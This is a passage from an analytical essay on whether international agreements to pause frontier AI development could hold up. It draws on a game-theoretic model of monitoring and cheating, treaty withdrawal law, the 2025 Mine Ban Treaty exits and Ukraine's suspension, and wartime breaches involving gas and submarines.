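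A fixed inspection standard can fail for the same reason, even if it looks adequate on the first day. Suppose inspectors must find any breach within a year, and the follower starts cheating at month 12. If they find the breach ten months later, they have met the standard, but the follower overtook the leader more than a month earlier.

The date depends heavily on the cost of monitoring, the speed of the response and how alike the two countries are.

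| Change from the baseline | Last month in which the agreement is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| One month's delay in responding | 14.8 |
| Two months' delay | 10.9 |
| Two months' delay, with monitoring at half the cost | 25.4 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Follower gets 61% of its initial progress from the leader's ideas | 8.0 |
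| Follower gets 41% of its initial progress from the leader's ideas | 2.5 |
| Follower has equal compute but is six months behind | Never |
| Equal compute and capability, if a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| Leader would win 55% of strategic control in a race | 10.8 |

The window starts at 12 months and has to be at least 6.89, so a delay of more than about five months would rule out the agreement from the first day. The American government took eight times that long to begin research on a missile to match Russia's. A leading state would probably need to keep its restart plan ready throughout the pause, with the decision to restart largely made in advance.

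An agreement between similar rivals can be harder to keep than one between unequal rivals, although many people would expect the opposite. A follower with as much compute as the leader can catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the baseline. Halving the cost of monitoring would make that agreement possible at the start. If the two countries also have equal capability, any secret progress immediately puts the cheat ahead. Whether the other country has time to respond then depends on how big a lead must be to be decisive. In Gan's example, a six-month threshold is too short for any agreement, and a 12-month threshold gives the two countries about a year.

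An agreement could also last longer if complying became more valuable, for instance because both countries shared a standard of safety research. But all these dates are for a pause of at most three years, whereas Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal, would have the United States and China pause for five.

### How well the assumptions fit

Gan's assumed doubling every six months means quadrupling every year, which is faster than most recent estimates of the growth in compute. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. Its more recent figures are lower. Computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to its *Data Insights*, and it reports that the amount added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Gan's assumption is closer to the growth of a single leading company, OpenAI, whose computing power grew about fourfold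 a year.

An agreement has more time if compute grows more slowly. In a rough calculation with Gan's equations, keeping the initial catch-up time at 12 months, the last supportable date moves from month 18.9 to about month 23 if compute triples every year, and to about month 27 if it doubles every nine months.

But a secret programme might depend less on raw computing power than on how many AI agents it could use for research. Epoch AI estimates that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in the same year, faster than Gan assumes. A treaty could also change the figures by limiting chip production or by giving each country a reason to stockpile chips in case the agreement collapsed.

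The six-month lag is plausible. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model for cyber tasks, from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed as well as the leading closed models had six or seven months earlier. This finding covers one skill and one class of models, so it is weak evidence about what either country keeps private.

The model may give the follower too little compute, however. The follower's own research proceeds as if it had 1.7 per cent of the leader's computing power. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, at 7 per cent of the capacity of the biggest American one. This compares only two sites, and the ratio between national totals could be quite different. But a follower with 7 per cent of the leader's compute would be close to the case in the table that ends at month 8.0. More realistic inputs could therefore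 move the date either way, and the finding that the window shrinks is more reliable than any particular month.

Neither the cost of monitoring nor the payoffs are based on data. Gan takes the 18-month period of rapid AI progress and its 75 per cent risk of catastrophe from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), which gives both numbers as examples and describes them as highly uncertain. The payoffs assume lower risks. When Gan replaces these with the risks from his own simulation, the agreement is supportable only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

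In the model, being overtaken also counts as a decisive loss. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the paused leader. But the leader restarts on schedule at month 36 and still reaches the most advanced level of AI first, at month 39.6. So overtaking is decisive only if the follower can use its temporary lead to do something lasting, such as disabling the leader's data centres. A government that did not believe a temporary lead could be used this way would feel less pressure to cheat and less need to punish cheating.

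Gan leaves out repeated renewal, which might make the agreement last longer than he calculates, but several of his other simplifications probably make it look too durable. He assumes that every finding is true and public, so nobody has to persuade allies or respond to a false alarm. He also assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond to a breach by the leader, even though the leader's compute is growing too. If that window also shrank, the date could fall to month 12.4. Finally, he counts only the expense of monitoring, whereas Coe and Vaynman's work suggests that the secrets it reveals could be a greater obstacle.

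### What a survival threat does to the clock

Gan's game doesn't include an outside danger such as an invasion. We can add one by assuming that a successful breakout would also save the state, which raises T. The calculation below raises T for the follower and keeps every other value the same.

| T, the value of an undetected breakout | Chance of detection needed | Window needed (months) | Last supportable month |
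|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 32% | 6.9 | 18.9 |
| 3.4 | 38% | 8.5 | About 13 |
| 3.6 | 42% | 9.9 | About 7 |
| 3.8 | 46% | 11.2 | About 3 |
| 3.92 | 49% | 12.0 | 0 |
| 5.0 | 63% | 17.7 | Never |

Once T exceeds about 3.9, an increase of less than a quarter, the agreement cannot be sustained, even on the first day. Inspectors could still deter the follower if they had about an even chance of catching it in time, but that much monitoring would cost more than either country gains from cooperating.

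A threat can do as much damage to the agreement by making compliance worth less. Suppose the follower might be conquered during the pause if it complies, and that resuming its AI programme would remove this danger even if the leader found out and raced. A 9 per cent chance of conquest would then lower C, the value of complying, so much that the agreement could not be supported from the start. If resuming would remove the danger only if it went undetected, the threshold is about 16 per cent. These thresholds are quite low because the state would be paying for monitoring while remaining exposed to conquest.

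An agreement can be harder to sustain when one government fears for its survival than when both do. Suppose a government comes to value strategic control, Z, twice as highly because it thinks a dominant rival would end its independence. If both governments feel this way, both also gain more from an agreement and will pay for more monitoring, so the agreement remains supportable until about month 11. If only the follower does, deterring it takes more monitoring, but the leader will pay no more than before. Each country would have to pay 1.56 on the first day, slightly more than the 1.5 the leader gains by cooperating. The follower could solve the problem by covering a small part of the leader's share, if it were willing to pay extra for monitoring of its own conduct.

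Limits on battlefield AI are much harder to sustain. If the technology carries no extra risk of global catastrophe, as in the earlier example where T is 3.7 and R is 1.9, a state caught cheating has less to fear from the race that follows. Deterring it then requires a 67 per cent chance of timely detection. With monitoring at the same cost, the window would have to be about four years, but an army that switches on forbidden drone software may know within weeks whether this has saved its front.

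Even instant detection might not deter the invaded state whose drones are being jammed. The enemy could respond by switching on autonomous targeting in its own drones, but the defender's drones would still work despite the jamming. If the defender prefers that outcome to obeying the rule while its front collapses, R is greater than C, and the threat to respond in kind does not deter it, however good the monitoring is. The defender would also have little reason to hide its breach, except from the allies and other governments whose reaction it feared.

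## Legal exits from treaties and the Mine Ban Treaty withdrawals

A government with little reason to hide its defection may first look for a lawful way out, because allies can more easily keep helping a state that has followed the rules. Most arms-control treaties allow withdrawal. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reviews treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, the climate and the ozone layer. Their provisions for ending obligations mainly set out how a dissatisfied state may leave. None sets conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose.

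### The supreme-interests clause

The best-known exit clause is in the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which nearly all states without nuclear weapons have promised not to acquire them. Under Article X, a party may withdraw if it "decides that extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of this Treaty ...". It must notify the other parties and the UN Security Council three months in advance and describe the events.

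The word "decides" leaves the judgement to the withdrawing government. The events must relate to nuclear weapons, but no court or committee has to approve the government's reasons. The three-month notice period gives the Security Council time to persuade or threaten the government. Other states can still dispute a withdrawal afterwards, as many have done with North Korea's.

A government that feared for its survival would satisfy such a clause, but so would one with much milder worries. The withdrawal clause in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles, had nearly the same wording and required six months' notice. President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001, and the United States left on 13 June 2002. He argued that the treaty stopped his government from protecting Americans against missiles that terrorists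 or "rogue states" might launch. Such an attack could have killed many people, but the United States faced no imminent threat of conquest.

President Vladimir Putin called the American decision to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia declared that it no longer felt bound by START II, a treaty on cutting nuclear warheads that had never come into force. These were mild consequences for leaving one of the central agreements of the Cold War. If an AI treaty copied the withdrawal clause, a government could probably use it whenever a rival's progress worried it, long before its survival was at stake.

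The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 did not require a party to give a reason for leaving. It limited the battleships of five powers and allowed Japan three tons for every five allowed to Britain and the United States each. Any party could end the treaty for everyone by giving two years' notice, but not before the end of 1936. Japan, whose naval leaders wanted equality, gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for ending the treaty on that date.

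Japan used the two years to prepare for larger battleships. Its navy had begun design studies for the *Yamato* class in October 1934, and it laid down the first of these ships in November 1937. They displaced over 60,000 tons, against a treaty limit of 35,000. But the other powers also had two years to prepare. Britain laid down two new battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after the treaty expired. If Japan had breached the treaty secretly, Britain would not have had that time to prepare.

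### Exits under general international law

A government may want to leave a treaty that has no withdrawal clause, or may be unable to wait out the notice period in one that does. In either case, it can turn to the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how treaties work and end. If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, the convention forbids a state to withdraw unilaterally unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it.

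One of the exceptions is material breach, the violation of a provision essential to a treaty's purpose. If one party to a two-party treaty commits such a breach, the other may suspend or end the treaty. In a larger treaty, a party specially affected by the breach may suspend its obligations towards the violator. Any innocent party may suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every party's position, a rule written with disarmament in mind.

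In February 2019, the United States cited Russia's deployment of the banned cruise missile described in the previous section as a material breach of the intermediate-range missile treaty. It immediately suspended its obligations under the treaty and gave six months' notice of withdrawal. A government that only suspects a secret AI training run is in a weaker position because it cannot show others a breach.

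A state may also leave or suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform what they still have to do. Finke thinks an AI agreement might meet this test if a country outside it gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than its members. No government should count on winning this argument, though. Robert Kolb, a professor of international law in Geneva, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine’s Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026) that no international tribunal has found such a change since the Vienna Convention came into force in 1980.

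The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, considered such a claim in 1997. Hungary had abandoned a 1977 treaty that committed it and Czechoslovakia to building dams on the Danube. It cited the end of communism, the project's shrinking profitability and new knowledge about the environment. The court ruled that these changes did not radically transform Hungary's obligations. According to Practice Source's *Ukraine and the Future of the Ottawa Convention*, the court's reasoning also means that states can leave a treaty only on the grounds in the Vienna Convention.

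Hungary also pleaded necessity. This doctrine excuses a breach if it was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril and did not seriously damage an essential interest of the other states. A government cannot plead necessity if it helped to cause the emergency or if the rule it broke excludes the plea. The court held that Hungary had not shown an imminent peril and had contributed to the situation. It added that necessity never ends a treaty, so the duty to comply returns as soon as the emergency is over.

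These conditions resemble the beliefs that make a breach look necessary to a government, but a court would want evidence that the conditions were met, and would probably ask for it years after the war.

German jurists of the late nineteenth century went much further. Under their doctrine of *Kriegsräson*, military necessity overrode the laws of war when an army was in extreme danger. Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg made a related argument to parliament on 4 August 1914, when German troops invaded Belgium in violation of an 1839 treaty that guaranteed its neutrality. He said that necessity knows no law, but he also admitted that the invasion was wrong and promised to make good the damage once Germany had reached its military goals.

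Courts rejected the doctrine after the Second World War. In 1948 the American tribunal at Nuremberg that tried directors of the Krupp arms company observed that one side in every war must lose, and that the people who wrote the rules had known this. If a state could set the rules aside whenever it considered its situation critical, there would be no rules left. Armies may now plead military necessity only where a rule allows for it, as the rule against destroying enemy property does.

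### The 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons and survival

The ICJ's advisory opinion of 8 July 1996 partly reopened the question of survival, which the rejection of *Kriegsräson* had seemed to settle. The UN General Assembly had asked whether international law ever permitted the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The court replied that this would generally violate the law of armed conflict, but that it could not say definitively whether a state might lawfully use them in an extreme case of self-defence, when its "very survival" was at stake.

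The judges split seven to seven on this paragraph, and the court's president, Mohammed Bedjaoui, used his casting vote to pass it. Three judges voted against it because they thought nuclear weapons were unlawful in every case. Rosalyn Higgins, who also voted against it, objected that the court had avoided the question.

The court did not decide that an exception for survival exists. It also left open who determines whether a state's survival is at stake, whether a state could use the weapons to save an ally, and whether the fall of a regime would count.

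A government that wanted to break an AI treaty might cite the opinion, but would find little support in it. In 1996 no general treaty banned nuclear weapons outright, so the court was interpreting general law, not excusing a state from a specific promise. Bedjaoui himself warned in a separate declaration that it would be foolhardy to put a state's survival above all other considerations, especially the survival of humanity. His warning would apply with some force to a government that gambled on an uncontrollable AI system to avoid defeat.

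### Clauses that delay withdrawal until a war ends

States would most want to leave a treaty that regulates warfare during a war, when its rules are supposed to protect people. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 therefore postpone the effect of a wartime withdrawal until peace. Under the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, also called the Ottawa Convention, a withdrawal takes effect six months after notice, but a state that is engaged in an armed conflict at that point stays bound until the conflict ends. This rule applies to the victim of an invasion as well as to the aggressor.

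The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons lets a state withdraw if extraordinary events jeopardize its supreme interests, but the withdrawal cannot take effect while that state is in an armed conflict. No state with nuclear weapons has joined the treaty, so nobody knows whether one would obey the wartime restriction.

| Treaty | Reason a state must give | Notice | Effect of a war |
|---|---|---|---|
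| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | None | Two years, ending no earlier than 31 December 1936 | No special rule |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Extraordinary events that jeopardise its supreme interests | Three months | No special rule |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | The same | Six months | No special rule |
| Mine Ban Treaty (1997) | A full explanation of its reasons | Six months | Exit waits until the war ends |
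| Nuclear ban treaty (2017) | Extraordinary events that jeopardise its supreme interests | Twelve months | Exit waits until the war ends |

### Five neighbours of Russia leave before a war

The Mine Ban Treaty forbids its members to use, produce, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or disturbs them. It does not cover anti-vehicle mines. Russia, China and the United States never joined. No member left for a quarter of a century, and then five left within a few months.

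In March 2025, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended withdrawing from the Mine Ban Treaty to give their forces "flexibility and freedom of choice", according to the Polish Ministry of National Defence's *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, and Polish Ministers of Defence* (2025). The three Baltic states gave notice on 27 June, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. According to MAG, a mine-clearance charity, the Baltic states left on 27 December, and Finland and Poland were expected to follow on 10 January and 20 February 2026 respectively.

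In its withdrawal notice, Estonia called Russia's war on Ukraine an "existential threat" to neighbouring states. It described the withdrawal as a limited response, "based on the assumption" that mines could do much to slow an invading army (United Nations, *Estonia*, 2025). Finland cited its independence and the need to prepare for long, large-scale warfare (United Nations, *Finland*, 2025). These notices were enough because the treaty requires a full explanation but not a good one.

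None of the five was at war. *Legality and Reality* (2026), from the Estonian defence think tank ICDS, argues that they left while they still lawfully could, having seen that Ukraine could not. Even their timing carried some risk. If Russia had attacked Estonia in November 2025 and the fighting had continued past 27 December, Estonia would have remained bound by the treaty until the war ended.

This fits the earlier calculation about future danger. The wartime lock was meant to keep states in the treaty during wars, but it also gave states that feared war a reason to leave in peacetime, while they still could. A state that could have withdrawn on the day of an invasion might have stayed in the treaty until then, and perhaps never left.

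But fear of Russia cannot be the whole explanation, because Norway also borders Russia, and it stayed in the treaty and objected to Ukraine's attempt to suspend it. It is also uncertain how much the mines will help. ICDS cites the deep Russian defences that helped stop Ukraine's 2023 offensive. Those defences combined minefields with trenches and other obstacles, and they included anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty permits. They are good evidence that mines help a defender, but not that anti-personnel mines in particular decide whether a country survives.

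Since withdrawing, all five states have made plans for anti-personnel mines. Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million from domestic manufacturers, starting in 2026, and Finland plans to begin producing one million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). The Baltic states have included mines in their plans for a fortified border but would lay them only if fighting broke out, ICDS reports.

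The five states faced few consequences for leaving. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025) reports that at least 22 members of the treaty and more than 100 Nobel laureates expressed deep concern. Canada, which had championed the treaty and also leads NATO's force in Latvia, regretted the withdrawals but blamed them on Russia. When the members met in Geneva in December 2025, they noted the departures "with regret" and acknowledged that the five had exercised their sovereignty, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Final report* (2025). Abramson's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) reports that New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this wording was too weak.

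### Ukraine's attempt to suspend the treaty

Ukraine ratified the treaty in 2005, nine years before Russia first attacked. It was slow to destroy its stockpile but continued after the fighting began in 2014, reducing the total from about 5.6 million mines in 2015 to 3.4 million in 2020. Ukraine complained to the treaty's depositary in 2016 and 2018 about the position of a member under attack from a non-member and received no reply, according to the Lieber Institute's *Tentative Remarks on Ukraine’s Suspension of the Ottawa Convention* (2025). Inna Zavorotko and Oleksii Plotnikov, two lawyers at the Ukrainian defence ministry, wrote the paper in a personal capacity. After the full-scale invasion in 2022, Russian forces used at least 13 types of anti-personnel mine in Ukraine.

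On 29 June 2025 President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a decree on withdrawal from the Mine Ban Treaty. Under the treaty's terms, a withdrawal could not have taken effect before the war ended, so parliament passed a law on 15 July that suspended the treaty instead. Of the 334 members present, 299 voted for it and none against. The one-sentence notice that Ukraine sent to the United Nations on 18 July cites the Vienna Convention, dates the suspension to 17 July and gives no reasons. The United Nations' *Ukraine* (2025) reproduces the notice in full.

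Ukraine's foreign ministry said that Russia's mass use of mines gave it an "asymmetric advantage" and restricted Ukraine's right to defend itself, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Foreign Ministry explains withdrawal from Ottawa Convention* (2025). An explanatory note to the law also cited the failure of the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against Ukraine, and accused Russian leaders of wanting to destroy Ukraine as a nation and a state. The suspension was to last until the danger to Ukraine's independence had passed, and Ukraine would then return to the treaty.

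Zavorotko and Plotnikov describe a choice between accepting some harm to stop the Russian army and letting it advance. They argue that any ground Russia took would end up full of Russian mines anyway, so compliance would not have spared civilians. If they are right, Ukraine would have lost territory by keeping the treaty, without achieving the treaty's purpose there. The argument is less persuasive for land that Russia would not have reached, where new Ukrainian mines could endanger Ukrainian civilians for decades.

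#### The legal objections

Human Rights Watch's *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty Suspension* (2025) argues that the treaty does not allow suspension. Members promise never to use mines "under any circumstances", they cannot attach reservations, and they can leave only by withdrawing, which has no effect during a war. Russia's conduct does not help Ukraine's case either, because Russia never joined the treaty and so cannot breach it. Kolb adds that even if Russia were a member, the Vienna Convention would probably not let Ukraine suspend the treaty in response to a Russian breach, because it protects humanitarian provisions from such suspensions.

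The remaining ground is a fundamental change of circumstances, on which Ukraine relied. Human Rights Watch answers that Ukraine could have foreseen some armed conflict, whatever the scale, when it joined. Kolb thinks this is the wrong test, because the test under the Vienna Convention is what the parties actually foresaw. He thinks Ukraine could at least argue that it never imagined fighting a non-member that used mines freely. But the wartime lock is strong evidence against Ukraine on this point, because the treaty's drafters evidently foresaw that a member at war might want to leave and wrote the rule to prevent it.

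Human Rights Watch also points to Article 73 of the Vienna Convention, which puts the effects of an outbreak of hostilities outside the convention. This argument is weaker than it seems, because Article 73 only leaves the question to other law and, according to the legal commentary that Human Rights Watch quotes, states have historically treated war as a change of circumstances. The United States did so in 1941, when it stopped applying a treaty on how heavily merchant ships could be loaded. Zavorotko and Plotnikov concede that this precedent hardly fits a treaty meant for war.

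Kolb reasons that a state's right to withdraw from a treaty presumably includes the milder step of suspending it, but only under the conditions for withdrawal. A suspension on that basis would begin only when the war ended and Ukraine no longer needed it. Ukraine also acted too quickly. The Vienna Convention gives other parties at least three months to object, except in cases of special urgency, but Ukraine declared the treaty suspended from the day before it told anyone. The legal case against the suspension is therefore stronger than the case for it, although Kolb does not entirely rule out an argument from changed circumstances.

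#### What the other members did

Austria, Belgium and Switzerland objected on 17 October 2025, just within the three months, and Norway and Colombia followed. At the Geneva meeting in December, which Ukraine did not attend, the members affirmed that the treaty does not allow suspension. They called on Ukraine to "further engage" and invited it to a cooperative dialogue. Norwegian People's Aid welcomed the decision in *States Parties Affirm* (2025), arguing that accepting a suspension would have given every state at war a way around the treaty.

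The members upheld the rule but imposed no penalty on Ukraine. Zavorotko and Plotnikov had predicted this, noting that critics had no court or other body in which to hold Ukraine to account and that the meeting of members had no power to judge violations. Ukraine also continued to receive money for mine clearance. The National reported that it received 28 per cent of all such funding in 2025, although half of that year had passed before the suspension.

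The United States, Ukraine's most powerful supplier, helped it break the treaty by sending it anti-personnel mines in November and December 2024, more than half a year before the suspension. Members may not acquire such mines, so Ukraine was already in breach when it accepted them. The United States was not a member, so it broke no promise under the treaty, and having supplied the mines, it could hardly threaten to cut off aid over their use.

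#### New mines in 2025 and 2026

Ukraine claims to be free of the treaty's limits, and the evidence that it has used anti-personnel mines has grown stronger. In 2022 there were reports that its forces had fired rockets carrying the mines around the occupied city of Izium, and the government said it was investigating. By December 2025 photographs and videos increasingly suggested new use, though Human Rights Watch could not tell how much. *Landmine Monitor 2026*, which the International Campaign to Ban Landmines published on 24 November 2026, reports that Ukraine has acquired, produced and used newly assembled anti-personnel mines, according to a summary in Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). These include 3D-printed mines and types that drones can drop.

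The campaign and Human Rights Watch both want to abolish mines, so they have little sympathy for military arguments in favour of them. But the finding agrees with the purpose Ukraine gave for the suspension. It also shows why the legal dispute had so little practical effect. Ukraine was still a member bound by the treaty, but its factories made mines anyway. Because the treaty blocked a legal exit, Ukraine openly breached it instead of withdrawing.

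The treaty's bar on withdrawing during a war may still have done some good. Ukraine says it will return to the treaty after the war, and because it never stopped being a member, it would not have to join again. The other members can hold it to its duty to clear mined land and destroy its stockpile. The five states that left lawfully have made no such promise and have no further obligations under the treaty.

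### Lebanon joins during a conflict

While these six states were leaving the treaty, Lebanon joined it. Libnanews' *Anti-personnel mines* (2026) reports that Lebanon deposited its accession on 1 May 2026 and that the treaty came into force for the country on 1 November. Tamar Gabelnick, who directs the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, said that Lebanon had joined "in the midst of conflict" because it recognised that protecting civilians means upholding the law. The Marshall Islands and Tonga had joined in 2025, and Lebanon's accession brought the membership to 162.

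Lebanon's accession shows that a country in danger can accept a strict limit, even one it cannot leave while it is fighting. It does not show that Ukraine could have safely complied. Lebanon has repeatedly fought Israel, which, like Russia, is outside the treaty. But anti-personnel mines would do nothing against air strikes, and Lebanon's south is heavily contaminated with them, so the country probably gave up little protection and had much to gain from clearing them. Ukraine, by contrast, faced infantry attacks along a very long front, where mines could help slow the attackers.

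### How an exit clause affects who joins

In *Exit, No Exit* (2010), political scientists Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau studied withdrawal clauses across a large sample of treaties. A withdrawal clause makes it safer to join a treaty, because a government can leave if the agreement turns out badly. But it also lets the government leave when the other members most need it to stay. Kolb, however, worries that strictly barring withdrawal during war may discourage states from joining treaties on warfare at all.

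An exit clause can make a state willing to join an agreement, but it also lets the state leave in an emergency. Suppose a hypothetical agreement is worth 1 to a state in normal times, but there is a 10 per cent chance of an emergency in which complying would mean a loss of 20. If the state would comply even then, its expected value from joining without an exit is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1, so it refuses. If it could leave after a notice period that exposed it to only 30 per cent of the loss, its expected value would be 0.9 − 0.1 × 6 = 0.3, and it would join.

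But the other members can leave too. If knowing this made the agreement worth less than about 0.67 in normal times, the state would be better off not joining, even with the right to leave.

A government that planned to break the agreement in an emergency, and expected a penalty of only 5 for doing so, would expect 0.9 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 from an agreement without an exit. It would join, while the law-abiding government stayed away. It would comply in the emergency only if the penalty exceeded 20. A wartime lock with weak penalties can therefore attract the states that are least likely to respect it. Nothing suggests that Ukraine joined in bad faith, since it spent years destroying its mines. But future members of any treaty with such a lock have now seen that Ukraine ignored one with few consequences.

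### Finke's case for four months' notice

Finke applies the same dilemma to a cap on the compute anyone may use to train an AI system. He assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed, some less capable countries have not, and members cannot physically shut down each other's data centres. If leaving were too hard, a member would be more likely to break the agreement, so he recommends a supreme-interests clause with four months' notice.

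He bases the four months on a scenario in which an outsider that was far behind suddenly obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit, but still has to build a data centre to house them. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt data centre takes 12 months, but one company completed a large AI facility in around four. If the members give notice when the outsider starts building, they will be free to train larger systems by the time it finishes. A four-month notice period would be fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed.

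The calculation depends on a high cap. Finke assumes a cap roughly equal to what a single American data centre contributes to a leading training run, and accepts that smaller facilities would be faster to build. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets its limit so low that 10,000 top-end chips could exceed it in about three days. An outsider could probably install that many chips in existing buildings in much less than four months, and the members would still be waiting when it exceeded the limit.

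Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no capable country remained outside the agreement. He cites disputes over how states have used such clauses and the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty. But he places Japan's notice of withdrawal at the end of a 24-year period, when it came less than 13 years after the treaty was signed. Japan stayed in the treaty only until its first chance to leave, so the example is weak support for omitting the clause. Without one, a frightened member of an AI agreement would have to rely on material breach or changed circumstances, or violate the agreement.

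Finke's scenario also concerns an outsider catching up, not a member that suspects another member of cheating. If a rival were cheating, four months' notice would warn it and further delay the honest state, when Gan's response window may have shrunk to less than six months. An honest state with good evidence could suspend the agreement at once for material breach, but one with only a suspicion could not.

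Nor would a four-month notice period help a state that is already under attack and might lose its front within weeks.

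## Gas and submarine warfare in wars fought for survival

A state under attack had no quick legal way to withdraw from the rules on gas and submarines. The 1899 Hague declaration on gas shells required a year's notice of withdrawal, and the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of gas in war, had no withdrawal clause. Governments that wanted to use these weapons therefore broke the rules or argued that the rules did not apply. Others had the weapons but did not use them while facing invasion or defeat.

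### German gas at Ypres in 1915

Germany, France, Britain and other powers had promised in the Hague declaration not to use projectiles whose only purpose was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. By the spring of 1915 the German army had failed to win the quick victory it had planned and was fighting on two fronts. Its chief, General Erich von Falkenhayn, doubted that Germany could defeat all its enemies in a long war. But no enemy was about to overrun Germany, and its troops held most of Belgium and part of France.

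The chemist Fritz Haber proposed releasing chlorine from cylinders so the wind would carry it to enemy trenches. On 22 April 1915 German troops released about 170 tons on French, Algerian and Canadian soldiers near Ypres in Belgium, according to The Herald's *Memo from Winston Churchill to General Ismay*. Germany's defenders argued that a cylinder was not a projectile and that France had used gas first, by which they meant small amounts of tear gas. The wording of the declaration supports the point about cylinders, but a separate Hague rule banned poison of any kind.

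The chlorine opened a gap several kilometres wide, but the German command had treated the attack as an experiment and had too few reserves nearby to exploit it. British troops used gas themselves that September, and by the end of the war a quarter of the artillery shells that both sides fired contained chemicals, writes von Hippel (2022), a professor of environmental health. Germany's local advantage lasted a few days, and its own troops later faced gas attacks for more than three years.

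### German submarines in 1917

Under the customary rules of naval war, a warship had to stop and search a merchant ship and get its crew to safety before sinking it. A submarine that surfaced to do this was an easy target. Germany nevertheless promised the United States in May 1916 that its U-boats would follow the rules.

By the following winter the British blockade had left German cities so short of food that people were living on turnips, and Germany's main ally, Austria-Hungary, was close to exhaustion. German leaders had good reason to think they would lose a long war. In December 1916 Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff calculated that if U-boats attacked without warning and sank 600,000 tons of shipping a month, Britain would have to make peace within five months, before American help could matter. Bethmann Hollweg, still chancellor, feared the plan would bring the United States into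 the war but gave way in January. Germany publicly justified the campaign as a reply to the blockade, which it considered illegal.

The campaign began on 1 February 1917, and the United States declared war on 6 April. In the first five months the U-boats sank roughly the tonnage that Holtzendorff had promised, but Britain did not give in. It rationed shipping space, grew more food and began sending merchant ships in convoys. Legro judges in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (1994) that American hostility contributed significantly to Germany's defeat. The breach was meant to make Germany safer, but it made Germany's position worse. Germany also had an alternative, since President Woodrow Wilson was trying to mediate when Holtzendorff made his calculation.

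### The American order of 7 December 1941

The major powers wrote the old rule into a treaty in London in 1930 and reaffirmed it in 1936. Within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor, Admiral Harold Stark, the head of the US Navy, ordered unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan.

The attack had crippled the Pacific Fleet's battleships and Japan was threatening the Philippines, but it had no prospect of conquering the United States. American naval planners had already been discussing unrestricted submarine warfare for months, so the attack was more an opportunity to adopt it than the reason for doing so. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet for most of the war, later justified the order by citing Japan's attack without warning on American bases and ships.

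The campaign started badly because American submariners had trained mainly to attack warships and the navy needed 21 months to identify and fix its defective torpedoes, according to The Strategy Bridge's *Fire One, Fire Ten*. American submarines went on to sink more than half of the merchant tonnage that Japan lost. Nobody punished the United States for the campaign. When the Nuremberg tribunal sentenced the German U-boat commander, Karl Dönitz, in 1946, it did not base his sentence on his breaches of the submarine rules, partly because the Americans had fought the same way.

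The United States broke the rule because doing so offered a large advantage and carried very little risk of punishment, so fear for survival does not explain every wartime breach.

### Iraq's chemical attacks on Iran

Iraq and Iran had both joined the Geneva Protocol. Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980, but by mid-1982 Iranian forces had driven it out and were attacking in turn. Iran's leaders wanted Saddam Hussein removed. Over the next five years their forces repeatedly threatened Basra, Iraq's second city, and the war Saddam had started put his own regime in real danger.

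Iraq used mustard gas on a growing scale from 1983. In 1984 it became the first state to use a nerve agent in battle when it attacked with tabun. UN investigators confirmed the attacks that year. Iraq denied them until July 1988, when its foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, admitted that it had used chemical weapons. He said that Iran had used them first and that Iraq had the right to defend itself against invasion. The investigators had found much stronger evidence against Iraq than against Iran.

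The UN Security Council condemned the use of chemical weapons but imposed no sanctions. The United States, which did not want Iran to win, continued to give Iraq military intelligence. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft killed several thousand people with gas in Halabja, a Kurdish town inside Iraq. Gas helped Iraqi troops recapture the Faw peninsula in April, and Iran accepted a ceasefire that summer.

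Gas was only one cause of Iran's defeat, along with exhaustion and Iraq's advantage in tanks and aircraft. But Iraq's regime survived, and the breach had very few consequences for it at the time. Other governments could have punished Iraq but preferred not to weaken it while Iran might win.

### Britain's plan to gas an invasion in 1940

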